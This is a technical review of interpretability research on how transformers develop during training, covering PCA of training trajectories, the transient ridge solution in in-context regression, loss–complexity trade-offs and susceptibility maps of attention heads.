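Hoogland and colleagues recommend treating Lissajous curves as the null hypothesis. They simulated a random walk with 5,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the same size as the language model's record, and plotted its first four principal component scores next to those of the two networks. Many of the networks' scores resembled the random walk's waves only during certain stages. They take this as a sign that the curves can contain real information, but the evidence is weak. A random walk whose step lengths change also has waves that are stretched in some periods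 and compressed in others, and the simulation did not match the networks' step lengths.

Explained variance is sometimes more informative, as it was for the language model's positional embedding. The researchers applied PCA to the vectors for the 1,024 positions at one checkpoint and again saw Lissajous-like curves. But by step 6,400, PC1 explained 94.2 per cent of the variance, far more than the 61 per cent for a random walk. They concluded that the vectors lay roughly along a line, possibly a curved one. The language model's training trajectory has no such excess in PC1.

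### What the forms might represent

The centre of a form has three coordinates in the essential subspace. Multiplying each coordinate by its principal component and adding the results gives a list of 10,000 logits, one for each recorded token. Hoogland and colleagues looked for patterns among the largest positive and negative values in this list.

In the language model's first form, many of the largest values occur where the next token starts with a space and so begins a new word, and many of the most negative occur where it continues a word, such as in the middle of "plaintiff" or "Mumbai". The researchers interpret the form as a heuristic to "keep words short". As the network moves towards this form, it should become more likely to end the current word and start another, though other parts of the gradient can still raise the logits of correct continuations.

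The form's coordinates are 99, −5 and 14, so PC1 accounts for about 98 per cent of its squared length, and its logits are almost the same as PC1 multiplied by 99. Hoogland and colleagues found that PC1 separates new words from continuations in much the same way. Their interpretation of the form therefore describes the main direction of the whole run, with little that is particular to step 7,000. Any other point far enough along PC1 in the same direction would show a similar pattern.

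The second form has coordinates −21, 33 and 30, so no single component dominates. An unusually large share of the logits more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean come from induction patterns, where a pair of tokens repeats an earlier pair. In one example, from a passage about a NASA mission, the network has to complete "Europa" 56 tokens after an earlier mention. The large share of induction patterns fits the timing of the form, since the induction heads had just developed.

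But some induction patterns also have very low logits. The first five examples below −1.5 standard deviations are all repeated Unicode replacement characters, which computers display when they can't decode part of a text. A solution that simply copied earlier patterns should favour these repetitions too. It is also unclear how this form fits the idea of a heuristic that the network later abandons. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the final stage and reported no evidence that the network stopped using induction.

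They use the four regression forms as possible evidence for smaller stages within the main ones, but do not interpret the forms themselves. They had placed the main boundaries at plateaus in the LLC curve, and they found these substages by relaxing the threshold for a plateau, which added candidate boundaries at steps 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000.

The paper gives each form a range of influence, a period in which the trajectory stays at a nearly constant distance from its centre. The third form's range, from step 90,000 to 125,000, overlaps with the first layer norm weights reaching zero and the decline on large inputs. The fourth form's range, from step 150,000 to 190,000, overlaps with the spread of the collapse to earlier layers. These changes take tens of thousands of steps, so an overlap is easy to find and is weak evidence of what a form represents. Comparing the forms with known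 solutions would be more informative, and regression suits this because a researcher can calculate the predictions of standard methods on the same inputs.

### Whether the forms recur across seeds

The regression stages came in the same order in different runs, although their boundaries moved slightly. In the later version of the paper, Hoogland and colleagues report similar stages for other seeds in both settings. Both findings concern stages identified with the LLC. The 2024 paper lists the times and coordinates of forms only for seed 1 and refers readers to an online repository for figures from the other runs. It doesn't say whether the same forms appeared in those runs, or when and with what shape.

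For the 2024 paper, Hoogland and colleagues trained the two-layer language model only once, and their results for the one-layer version do not include essential dynamics. Olsson and colleagues came closest to replicating the language model's curve when they saw an early turn in many models with more than one layer. Their result supports a bend near the first form, but they ran PCA on losses instead of logits and did not test for a shared centre. No comparable evidence exists for the second form.

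## Projecting many training runs together: the transient ridge solution

Hoogland and colleagues computed separate principal components for each training run, so their plots don't show whether two runs pass through the same behaviour. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll and colleagues applied one PCA to 24 runs and plotted them on the same axes, a method they call joint trajectory PCA. Several of the networks first moved towards ridge regression, a standard method that works for any regression task, and later left it for a method specialised to the tasks in their training data. Carroll and colleagues call this detour "transient ridge".

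### One set of axes for all the runs

Let $F_M$ be the table of outputs for a network trained on $M$ different tasks, with one row per checkpoint. The researchers stack the tables of all the runs:

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} F_1 \\ F_2 \\ \vdots \\ F_\infty \end{pmatrix}$$

Carroll and colleagues then run the usual PCA on this table, with one average row $\bar a$ and one set of principal components $v_1, v_2, \dots$ for all the runs. A known solution with predictions $g$ on the same inputs becomes a single point with scores $(g - \bar a)\cdot v_k$. They leave these points out of the PCA, so the axes depend only on the networks' outputs.

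Sharing the axes also weakens one cause of artificial turns. If a run has its own PCA, its PC1 and PC2 scores must be uncorrelated over that run. When PC1 rises throughout, PC2 has to turn somewhere, because it would be correlated with PC1 if it only rose or only fell. In a joint PCA, the scores only have to be uncorrelated over all the runs together. One run's PC2 score can therefore turn while another's does not, and that difference needs an explanation. A turn that all the runs share could still be an artefact.

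### Two ways to solve the task

The networks were two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights. Each training sequence had 16 pairs of $x$ and $y$, with eight numbers in each $x$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2 = 0.125$ in each $y$. The number of possible tasks, $M$, ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one network received a new task for every sequence ($M = \infty$). Each larger task set contained all the tasks in the smaller ones. All the runs started from the same weights, and the PCA used 512 sequences from the one task that all the sets shared.

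A network can use the earlier pairs in a sequence to estimate the task vector $t$, then predict $y_k$ as $\hat t \cdot x_k$. If it knows the list of $M$ possible tasks, the best estimate is a weighted average of them:

$$\hat t_{\text{dMMSE}} = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m t_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m}, \qquad w_m = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j<k}(y_j - t_m\cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

This is the discrete minimum mean squared error predictor, or dMMSE. A task that fits the earlier pairs badly gets almost no weight. Ridge regression uses no list:

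$$\hat t_{\text{ridge}} = (X^{T}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{T}y$$

The rows of $X$ are the earlier inputs, $y$ lists their values, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Ridge gives the lowest expected error if the task vectors come from a Gaussian distribution, as they did in the experiments.

Suppose each task is one number instead of eight, the only known tasks are $t = 1$ and $t = -1$, and the first pair is $x = 1$, $y = 0.4$. The two tasks get weights $e^{-1.44}$ and $e^{-7.84}$, so dMMSE estimates a task of 0.997. Ridge estimates $0.4/1.125 = 0.36$. If the task is one of the two, dMMSE is almost certainly right. But if it is a new task with $t = 0.4$, ridge gets closer to it with more examples, while dMMSE stays near 1.

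In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues showed that transformers trained on few tasks end up behaving like dMMSE, while those trained on many end up behaving like ridge. A year later, Madhur Panwar and colleagues noticed that some networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks got better at new tasks during training and then got worse. Carroll and colleagues used the joint PCA to examine these runs.

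### The detour towards ridge

PC2 corresponded to the difference between dMMSE and ridge, although neither predictor was included in the PCA. Networks trained on very few tasks went straight to dMMSE. As the number of tasks $M$ increased up to 128, the curves bent further towards ridge before turning to dMMSE. Networks trained on 182 and 256 tasks finished between the two, and those trained on 362 or more went to ridge and stayed there.

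| Number of tasks | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Final behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | dMMSE |
| 46 | 3,300 | dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | dMMSE |
| 256 | 29,700 | between the two |
| 362 | 28,300 | ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | ridge |

The first two components account for only 27.5 per cent of the variance. This is still evidence of a common direction, because two components could account for at most about 9 per cent if 24 runs moved equally far in unrelated directions. Points that look close in the plot may be far apart in the directions it leaves out, so Carroll and colleagues also measured the distance from each network's predictions to both solutions using all 8,192 outputs. These distances confirmed which networks came close to ridge and which finished close to dMMSE.

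Three smaller architectures gave similar curves. Within each architecture, the runs started from the same weights. This makes it easier to attribute differences between the curves to the training tasks, but the runs don't show how much the curves would vary with other initial weights.

### Why this turn is easier to trust

Carroll and colleagues treat the turns in PC2 as meaningful because they coincide with the lowest points of the networks' loss on new tasks. They measured that loss on separate sequences with tasks drawn from the full Gaussian distribution.

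The match has a precise interpretation. On new tasks, ridge is the best possible predictor, so for any other predictor $f$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{ridge} - y)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \text{ridge})^2\big].$$

The first term on the right is the same for every network, so the loss on new tasks is lowest when the network's predictions on those tasks are closest to ridge in average squared distance. The turn in PC2 therefore coincides with the network's closest approach to ridge, a known solution, as measured on different inputs and without PCA.

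A turn in a single run's trajectory doesn't give this information on its own. To interpret the forms in the language model's trajectory, Hoogland and colleagues had to guess from lists of logits what the centre of each bend represented. Here, a formula gives the position of the ridge solution.

The training schedule is also an unlikely cause. The learning rate rose steadily for the first 50,000 steps and then stayed constant, so it did not change suddenly near the turns in the runs that left the ridge solution. The schedule was the same in every run, but the turns came at different times.

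To see which predictions contribute to PC2, the researchers averaged the absolute values of the component's entries over the 512 sequences, separately for each position. The third, fourth and fifth predictions had the largest averages. The network makes these predictions from only two to four pairs, too few to determine the eight numbers in the task vector. A predictor limited to a short list of tasks can often still identify the right one, but ridge cannot. The first two predictions contribute strongly to PC3, and the later ones contribute most to PC4.

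### Loss against complexity

As expected, a network eventually moves toward dMMSE, which has the lower loss on the training tasks. Its earlier approach to ridge is harder to explain. Carroll and colleagues suggest that ridge is simpler, and that the balance between loss and complexity changes during training.

They base this on the Bayesian formula from the later version of the 2024 paper, in which a region of weight space has a cost of roughly $n\ell + \lambda\log n$ after $n$ samples. Suppose that the ridge solution has a loss higher by $\Delta\ell$ and an LLC lower by $\Delta\lambda$, with both differences positive. Comparing the two costs shows that Bayesian inference prefers ridge as long as

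$$\frac{\log n}{n} > \frac{\Delta\ell}{\Delta\lambda}.$$

The left side shrinks as $n$ grows, so dMMSE eventually becomes the preferred solution. With $\Delta\ell = 0.01$ and $\Delta\lambda = 20$, for example, the switch comes at about 20,000 samples. Halving the loss difference delays it to about 43,000.

With few tasks, dMMSE should be simpler and more accurate than ridge, so the network should approach it directly instead of moving toward ridge first. With more tasks, dMMSE has to encode a longer list of tasks and its advantage in loss shrinks. The switch from ridge to dMMSE should therefore come later, and with enough tasks it may not come before training ends. This agrees with the order of the turns in the table.

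Measurements on the finished networks support part of the explanation. The loss difference between the two ideal predictors shrank as $M$ grew. The LLC of the networks that had reached dMMSE rose with $M$ and passed the LLC of the ridge network near the number of tasks where the detour begins.

Above $M = 32$, however, the estimated LLC of the dMMSE networks stopped rising, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. They suspect that these networks only partly approximated dMMSE. If the estimates are right, the later turns at 64 and 128 tasks must come mainly from the smaller loss difference. No network reached dMMSE for the largest task sets, so its LLC there is unknown. The sampler also had not fully settled at the final checkpoints of the runs with few tasks, which are among the checkpoints that represent dMMSE.

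The formula uses the number of samples, not training steps, but *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) cites one reason to think the comparison may carry over to training steps. In a 2023 study of a toy network, the loss fell as the LLC rose, both when Bayesian inference received more data and when gradient training ran for longer. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that the first phase in a toy reinforcement learning problem had a consistent LLC, 28.4 ± 5.7, across 25 seeds. These results suggest that the LLC can track changes in training, but they don't establish the inequality for transformers.

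The inequality also covers only one kind of transition. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) calls a switch from a simple solution to a more accurate one "Type-A", and a switch that lowers complexity at equal loss "Type-B". Grokking, in which the network memorises first, may be Type-B. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the same cost comparison to grokking. If the two losses are equal, the leading difference in cost is $(\lambda_a - \lambda_b)\log n$, which favours the simpler solution at every $n > 1$. This could explain why the network ends up at the simpler solution, but not why it memorises first.

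### The LLC during training

If a network moves from the ridge solution to a more complex one, its LLC should rise around that time. Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout every run and found that it did rise for some of the smaller intermediate values of $M$, close to the step where loss on new tasks was lowest.

For larger intermediate values of $M$, where the detour is more pronounced, the LLC rose less or not at all, though it stayed above that of the run with unlimited tasks. In every run, the LLC also fell later in training, possibly because of a collapse of internal weights like the one Hoogland and colleagues found. The turns at larger $M$ happen near or during this decline, which could plausibly hide a rise. But until someone prevents the collapse and measures the LLC again, the curves support the explanation for only some of the runs.

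### Fitting the balance to data

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea to make numerical predictions. They trained transformers on regression, on classification and on predicting the next ball drawn from an urn given the earlier draws. For each setting they defined a memorising predictor, which uses the training tasks themselves, and a generalising predictor, which uses only the distribution those tasks came from. In regression these are dMMSE and ridge.

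They model the network's output as a weighted average of the two. The log-odds of the memorising predictor after $N$ training steps are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big),$$

where $\Delta L$ is its advantage in loss and $K$ is a predictor's complexity. They estimate $K$ by compressing the code and data needed to run the predictor, so they can calculate it for an ideal predictor, which is impossible with the LLC. Only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the network's outputs.

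In regression, the model accounts for 97 per cent of the variance in the network's predictions on average, and its weight for the memorising predictor has a correlation of 0.99 with the network's measured position between the two predictors. That measurement uses distances to the predictors rather than PCA, so a researcher must know both solutions in advance, whereas joint trajectory PCA found the axis between them from the networks' outputs alone.

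The model also predicts that the time before a network switches to memorising grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this in the urn task, although the last two switches deviated from the predicted curve. The close fit supports a balance between loss and some form of complexity. But the complexity in the formula is that of a computer program, so the fit doesn't show that the LLC has the role Carroll and colleagues propose.

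### Ridge as an unfinished version of dMMSE

Another explanation does not require two competing solutions. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied kernel machines, which learn how to combine a fixed set of features but cannot develop new ones. In theory, these also approach ridge first and memorise later. Observing the later phase in kernel machines would take too much data, but Turnbull and Simon did observe it in a related network with random, nearly fixed features.

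According to their theory, these models learn the simplest polynomial parts of dMMSE first. They start with the average training task. If that average is zero, the next important part has the form

$$\hat y \propto \sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the input whose value the model has to predict. With many examples, $X^{T}X$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so ridge has nearly the same form. Only the higher-degree parts depend on the details that distinguish the particular training tasks from other Gaussian samples. On this view, a network near ridge has simply not finished learning dMMSE.

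This resembles learning modes in sequence, where a network passes a partial solution without being particularly attracted to it. The joint PCA shows that the networks approach the ridge solution but not why, so it is compatible with both views.

Turnbull and Simon also tested their theory on 12-layer transformers. They gave every network 256 tasks but varied the kurtosis of the task set, a fourth-order statistic that reflects how heavy its tails are. Networks trained on task sets with ordinary kurtosis began to memorise first, those with reduced kurtosis did so later, and those with none stayed close to ridge throughout training. So the number of tasks alone cannot determine when a network leaves ridge. The explanation by loss and complexity could account for this if kurtosis affects the loss difference or the LLC of the memorising solution. Measuring both in these networks would test whether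 it does.

### Whether every network eventually memorises

In the Bayesian formula, dMMSE eventually has the advantage over ridge for every finite $M$ if training lasts long enough, but Carroll and colleagues saw networks trained on many tasks stay near ridge. They considered limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to change, and a basic difference between Bayesian inference and gradient training as explanations, but could not decide among them. Smaller architectures had slightly lower thresholds, so capacity may have some effect.

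Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorisation even with many tasks, which is evidence against a strict threshold. Carroll and colleagues' results are also consistent with a small drift. With 362, 512 and 724 tasks, the loss on new tasks was lowest between steps 28,300 and 39,900, long before training ended at step 150,000. But the loss curves are nearly flat, so noise could explain these minima.

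Another task provides better evidence for a real limit. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ Markov chains, where the next state depends only on the current one. They disabled connections one at a time to find which ones each behaviour needed. The generalising networks used an induction head, while the memorising networks combined information from the whole sequence to identify the chain. In this setting, the two solutions are different mechanisms, which fits poorly with the idea that one is just an unfinished version of the other.

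Gibson and colleagues found that the time between the appearance of the generalising solution and its replacement grew roughly as

$$\frac{1}{(K^* - K)^2}.$$

The delay becomes infinite when the number of chains reaches $K^*$. Above that number, the network seems unable to store and retrieve any of the chains reliably, so it keeps generalising however long it trains. Regression may not have the same limit. Longer runs just above 362 tasks would help to show whether those networks stay at ridge permanently or leave it slowly.

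## Maps of development built from susceptibilities

An output curve has one point per checkpoint, so it can show that a network's behaviour changed but not which parts of the network were involved. In 2025, researchers at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation, began to draw maps in which each point is a token in its context. Each checkpoint gives a cloud of points, and development appears as a change in the cloud's shape between checkpoints. The points in a cloud have no order in time, so these maps avoid the cosine waves that PCA finds in random walks, though they have other artefacts.

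*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defined the coordinates and tested them mainly on fully trained networks. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) then followed them through training. Both papers use the two-layer language model from the 2024 paper and three more training runs with different seeds.

### What a susceptibility measures

In physics, a magnetic susceptibility is the rate at which a material's magnetisation responds to a weak magnetic field. Here the network takes the place of the material, and a small change in the data takes the place of the field. Suppose a researcher replaces a small fraction $h$ of the training text with text from another source, such as computer code. The average loss changes from $L$ to $L^h$, which favours slightly different weights. The susceptibility of a quantity $\phi$ is the rate at which its average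 over the favoured weights changes:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\,\langle \phi \rangle_h \Big|_{h=0}$$

The angle brackets denote an average over weight settings near the checkpoint, drawn in the same way as for the LLC.

Nobody has to retrain the network to find this derivative. A small $h$ multiplies the probability of each weight setting $w$ by about $1 - n\beta h\,\Delta L(w)$, where $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the old. The probabilities must still add up to one, so the average of $\phi$ changes by $-n\beta h$ times the covariance of $\phi$ and $\Delta L$. This gives

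$$\chi = -\operatorname{Cov}[\phi,\ \Delta L].$$

The new text can be as small as a single token $y$ after a context $x$. For $\phi$, Baker and colleagues use the rise in the average loss when only one component $C$, such as an attention head, moves away from the checkpoint. With $\ell_{xy}$ for the loss on that token, its susceptibility is

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L\big].$$

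For example, suppose three sampled settings of a head raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the token's loss exceeds the average by 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The covariance is 0.013, so the susceptibility is −0.013. Disturbing the head raises this token's loss more than the average loss, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. Baker and colleagues call this expression. If the excess losses were 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0 instead, the susceptibility would be +0.013, and they would say that the head suppresses the token, perhaps because it predicts a different continuation.

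The same token can have a positive or negative susceptibility, depending on its context. In scientific papers, one first-layer head has positive susceptibilities for "to" as an ordinary word and negative ones for "to" inside a typesetting command. A map with one point per vocabulary entry would average the two uses.

### Sampling the weights

The sampler runs once for each head, moving only that head's weights, and once for the whole network. For the values of single tokens, Baker and colleagues used four chains of 100 draws each. The pull towards the checkpoint had strength $\gamma = 300$, so a weight that the loss does not constrain has a standard deviation of about 0.06.

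They combine the two kinds of samples as follows:

$$\hat\chi^C_{xy} = -\big\langle \phi_C\,(\ell_{xy} - L)\big\rangle_C + \langle \phi_C\rangle_C\,\langle \ell_{xy} - L\rangle_{\text{all}}$$

The subscripts show which weights moved. If the last average also came from moving the head alone, this would be exactly minus the covariance within the head's own samples. As it stands, the estimate contains an additional term:

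$$\langle \phi_C\rangle_C\,\Big(\langle \ell_{xy} - L\rangle_{\text{all}} - \langle \ell_{xy} - L\rangle_C\Big)$$

Disturbing one head probably changes the losses much less than disturbing the whole network, in which case the part in large brackets is nearly the same for every head. That part measures how much more than average the token's loss rises when the whole network is disturbed, which affects how to interpret the largest axis of the map.

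To check the sampling, Baker and colleagues averaged the single-token values over each dataset and compared the averages with susceptibilities they had measured for the whole dataset. The correlation was 0.958, and the slope was 9.8 where theory predicts 10.

Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between the susceptibilities and the effect of ablating a head (setting its output to zero). They take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information, but it also means that a standard test of what a head does fails to confirm the individual values. They also found no simple relation between the values and each head's direct effect on the logits. Patterns across many tokens are better evidence for the method.

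### The main axes

Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each dataset and made a table for each layer, with one row per token and one column per head. They scaled every column to the same variance before applying PCA. In the first layer, the first three components explained 95.3, 1.8 and 0.7 per cent of the variance. In the second layer, they explained 99.1, 0.4 and 0.1 per cent.

PC1 weights all the heads in a layer about equally. It is positive for word endings, repeated patterns and closing brackets, and negative for spaces and tokens that start a word. The researchers suggest that it reflects word segmentation, one of the first problems a language learner has to solve.

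Part of this axis may simply reflect how the estimator works. Its additional term gives every head nearly the same list of values, apart from a scale factor that standardising the columns removes. PCA would turn this shared list into a component that weights all heads equally. Word endings are often easy to predict, so their loss may rise more when the whole network is disturbed. Baker and colleagues don't report the two terms separately, so it is unclear how much of PC1 comes from each.

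PC2 is more convincing, despite its small share of the variance. In each layer, it gives positive weight to the heads in the induction circuit and negative weight to the rest. The circuit here includes the previous-token and induction heads, as well as a head that attends to the current token. Earlier work had identified these heads by other means, and PC2 distinguished them in all four seeds, even though the heads in each role differed between runs. Among tokens, PC2 separates repeated patterns from word endings.

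When Wang and colleagues put all 16 heads in one table, PC1 explained 95.2 per cent of the variance at the end of training and PC2 2.6 per cent. The combined PC2 is harder to interpret because it mostly contrasts the first layer with the second. Within each layer, the heads in the induction circuit are at the positive end.

### How UMAP draws the cloud

For their map, Wang and colleagues took 20,000 tokens from each of 13 datasets, which gave 260,000 points with 16 coordinates each. They repeated the calculation at training steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, plotted the points with UMAP, a non-linear alternative to PCA, and coloured them by eight kinds of token pattern.

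UMAP first links each point to its nearest neighbours in the original space. It then arranges the points in two or three dimensions, pulling linked points together and pushing others apart. The plot keeps most neighbours close but can distort other distances and the overall shape.

According to *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), UMAP's ideal layout depends on little more than which points are linked. The gap between two clusters therefore doesn't reliably show how different they are, and the overall shape may also be misleading. UMAP also tends to spread points at a roughly even density, even when the density of the original data varies. If it uses too few neighbours, it can split one group into several.

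Biologists often use UMAP to plot cells by their gene activity. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023), Tara Chari and Lior Pachter argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data, and that such plots are a poor basis for exploration. Wang and colleagues cite this criticism, and they varied UMAP's number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any feature that did not appear at every setting.

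Their data are also much simpler than gene-activity data, with 16 coordinates and 98 per cent of the variance in two directions. But UMAP can still exaggerate the remaining 2 per cent. Among 260,000 points, many have almost the same PC1 and PC2 scores, so small differences along other directions can determine which points are neighbours.

| Feature of the map | Does linear PCA show it? |
|---|---|
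| Long, thin body | Yes, along PC1 |
| Repeated patterns apart from word endings | Yes, along PC2 |
| Streak of numbers | Only in PC5 |
| Fin of spacing tokens | Not in the first three components |

### Induction thickens the body

Wang and colleagues call the final map a "rainbow serpent" because it is long and thin with bands of colour. They describe its directions in anatomical terms. The long axis follows PC1, from tokens that most heads express to tokens that most heads suppress, and the belly-to-back axis follows PC2.

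At step 900, PC1 explained 98.8 per cent of the variance and the colours were mixed. At step 9,000, there were still no bands from belly to back. By step 17,500, the body had thickened, with repeated patterns on the belly and word endings along the back. Among the repeated patterns alone, PC2's share of the variance rose from 2.3 per cent at step 9,000 to 6.4 per cent at step 17,500. These shares come from linear PCA, so the thickening is not just an effect of UMAP.

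The induction heads formed between the same two checkpoints. Together with PC2's weights on the heads, this is good evidence that the thickening reflects the circuit. However, the network could complete some repeated patterns from *n*-gram statistics rather than by induction. Wang and colleagues excluded pairs whose second token is common after the first, but a rare pair can still belong to a familiar longer string.

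*Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities in reverse, to choose changes to the training data that should produce a particular change in the network. Re-weighting the data along PC2 made the induction circuit form earlier or later, which strengthens the evidence linking this axis to the circuit.

### The spacing fin

The unexpected discovery was a group of spacing tokens, which include spaces, tabs and line breaks. By step 9,000, some of them had separated from the main body. The group later rejoined the body, first at one end and then at the other, forming a structure called the spacing fin.

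Most tokens in the fin are spaces that follow other spaces. The run of preceding spaces gets longer towards the fin's outer edge, and the longest run in the sample contained 665 spacing tokens. These runs are common, especially in code, because the model has a small vocabulary and a stretch of blank text is often split into single spaces.

The fin is not visible in a plot of the first three principal components, where its tokens form a dense group inside the main body. But the heads' average susceptibilities, which are calculated without UMAP, also change with the length of the run. The network therefore seems to respond to long runs, though the fin's outline and the way it detached and rejoined are much less certain.

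Wang and colleagues suggest that the network has developed a way to count spaces, but they have not found the mechanism. The susceptibilities could instead reflect growing confidence that another space will follow, since this may become more likely as a run of spaces gets longer. Testing the network on texts where the correct next token depends on the exact number of spaces would help distinguish these explanations.

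### What recurs across seeds

All four runs gave maps with a similar arrangement of token patterns, with bands from belly to back and a spacing fin. But the fin's tokens separated from the body in seeds 1 and 2 and not in seeds 3 and 4.

Wang and colleagues interpret the similarities as a "universal body plan" that does not depend on which head performs which function. The similarities are clear, but the four networks share an architecture, a tokenizer and a training distribution. Their common layout may partly reflect how predictable each kind of token is. Comparing networks with different tokenizers would be a stronger test, particularly for the fin.

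### Comparison with output curves

Each coordinate in a susceptibility map belongs to a head, so the map can connect a change in development to particular parts of the network. PCA on the language model's logits doesn't provide this connection. Two networks with identical outputs can still have heads that respond differently when the sampler disturbs them.

Estimating susceptibilities takes much more computation than recording outputs. Baker and colleagues used 16 graphics processors for 50 hours each to estimate single-token susceptibilities at the final checkpoint of four networks. This came to about 200 processor-hours per network, compared with about 6 for training the model. For larger models, estimating susceptibilities for all 384 attention heads at one checkpoint cost about $2,000 with 410 million weights and about $5,000 with 1.4 billion. Recording outputs requires only forward passes,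 so an output curve can have thousands of checkpoints.

With so few checkpoints, the maps show only roughly when a change happened. The bands, for example, appeared sometime within an interval of 8,500 steps. Wang and colleagues also chose the checkpoints from the stages that the LLC had identified, so differences between the four maps are not independent evidence for those stage boundaries.

The average susceptibilities for each token pattern give a more detailed record. For repeated patterns, they were small until about step 2,000, rose slowly at first and then rose rapidly some time before step 10,000. The attention scores of the induction heads changed mostly after step 8,500, but a measure of how strongly these heads depend on the previous-token heads also began to rise around step 2,000. Susceptibilities may therefore detect the circuit while it is still forming.

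The output curve's two forms, at steps 7,000 and 17,700, are close to the beginning and end of the period when the induction circuit developed. But none of these papers tests whether a turn in the outputs coincides with a change in the susceptibilities. Testing this would require measuring both at the same closely spaced checkpoints.

Baker and colleagues built one set of trajectories that resembles essential dynamics more closely. At each of 29 checkpoints, they measured every head's susceptibility to a shift towards each dataset. This gave each dataset a curve through a space with one dimension per head, and they applied joint trajectory PCA to all the curves. The first three components explained 85.8, 10.8 and 1.6 per cent of the variance. PC2 gave large weights to the second-layer heads outside the induction circuit, and PC3 to the induction heads. They used this analysis to group the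 heads, not to look for stage boundaries at turns in the curves. Eleven of the 29 checkpoints came from the first 1,000 steps, so early training has a large influence on these components.

### Later maps and larger models

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied susceptibilities to Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million weights. They looked for clusters directly in the susceptibilities of 780,000 tokens and used UMAP only for illustration. Before clustering, they subtracted each token's average across the heads, which removes the shared component that dominated the earlier maps.

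They found 510 clusters. For example, asterisks used for multiplication were in different clusters from asterisks used for emphasis. About half the clusters, 259, matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a related model with 70 million weights. Sparse autoencoders use a very different method, which breaks a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

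The clusters also held together in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, whereas random sets of tokens did not. But when Gordon and colleagues searched the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 clusters, perhaps because sampling gets harder with more weights. Their maps describe finished models, so they don't show when the clusters formed.

Other work uses similar covariances without assigning them to heads. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) maps images by how their losses vary together when an image classifier's weights change. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* tracks the influence of training examples on a network over time. Unlike the LLC, its measure is defined at any checkpoint, not just at a minimum of the loss.

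Researchers have also applied susceptibilities beyond language, as in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026). *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) warns of misleading artefacts in UMAP plots and relies on PCA and linear classifiers to decide which clusters are real.

The sampler may be a more serious problem than the plots. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied LLC estimates for parts of Pythia-1B in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. With the usual pull towards the checkpoint, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected almost nothing but the pull.

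Ji and colleagues instead measured the curvature of the loss within a region where the predictions stay the same, for all 144 attention heads and feed-forward layers at 154 checkpoints. Changes in curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in how much the model's bracket matching depended on each component, but much of this correlation came from a trend common to the whole model. Susceptibility estimates use the same kind of sampler as the LLC, so a map of a large model would need a similar check that the sampled networks still behave like the checkpoint.
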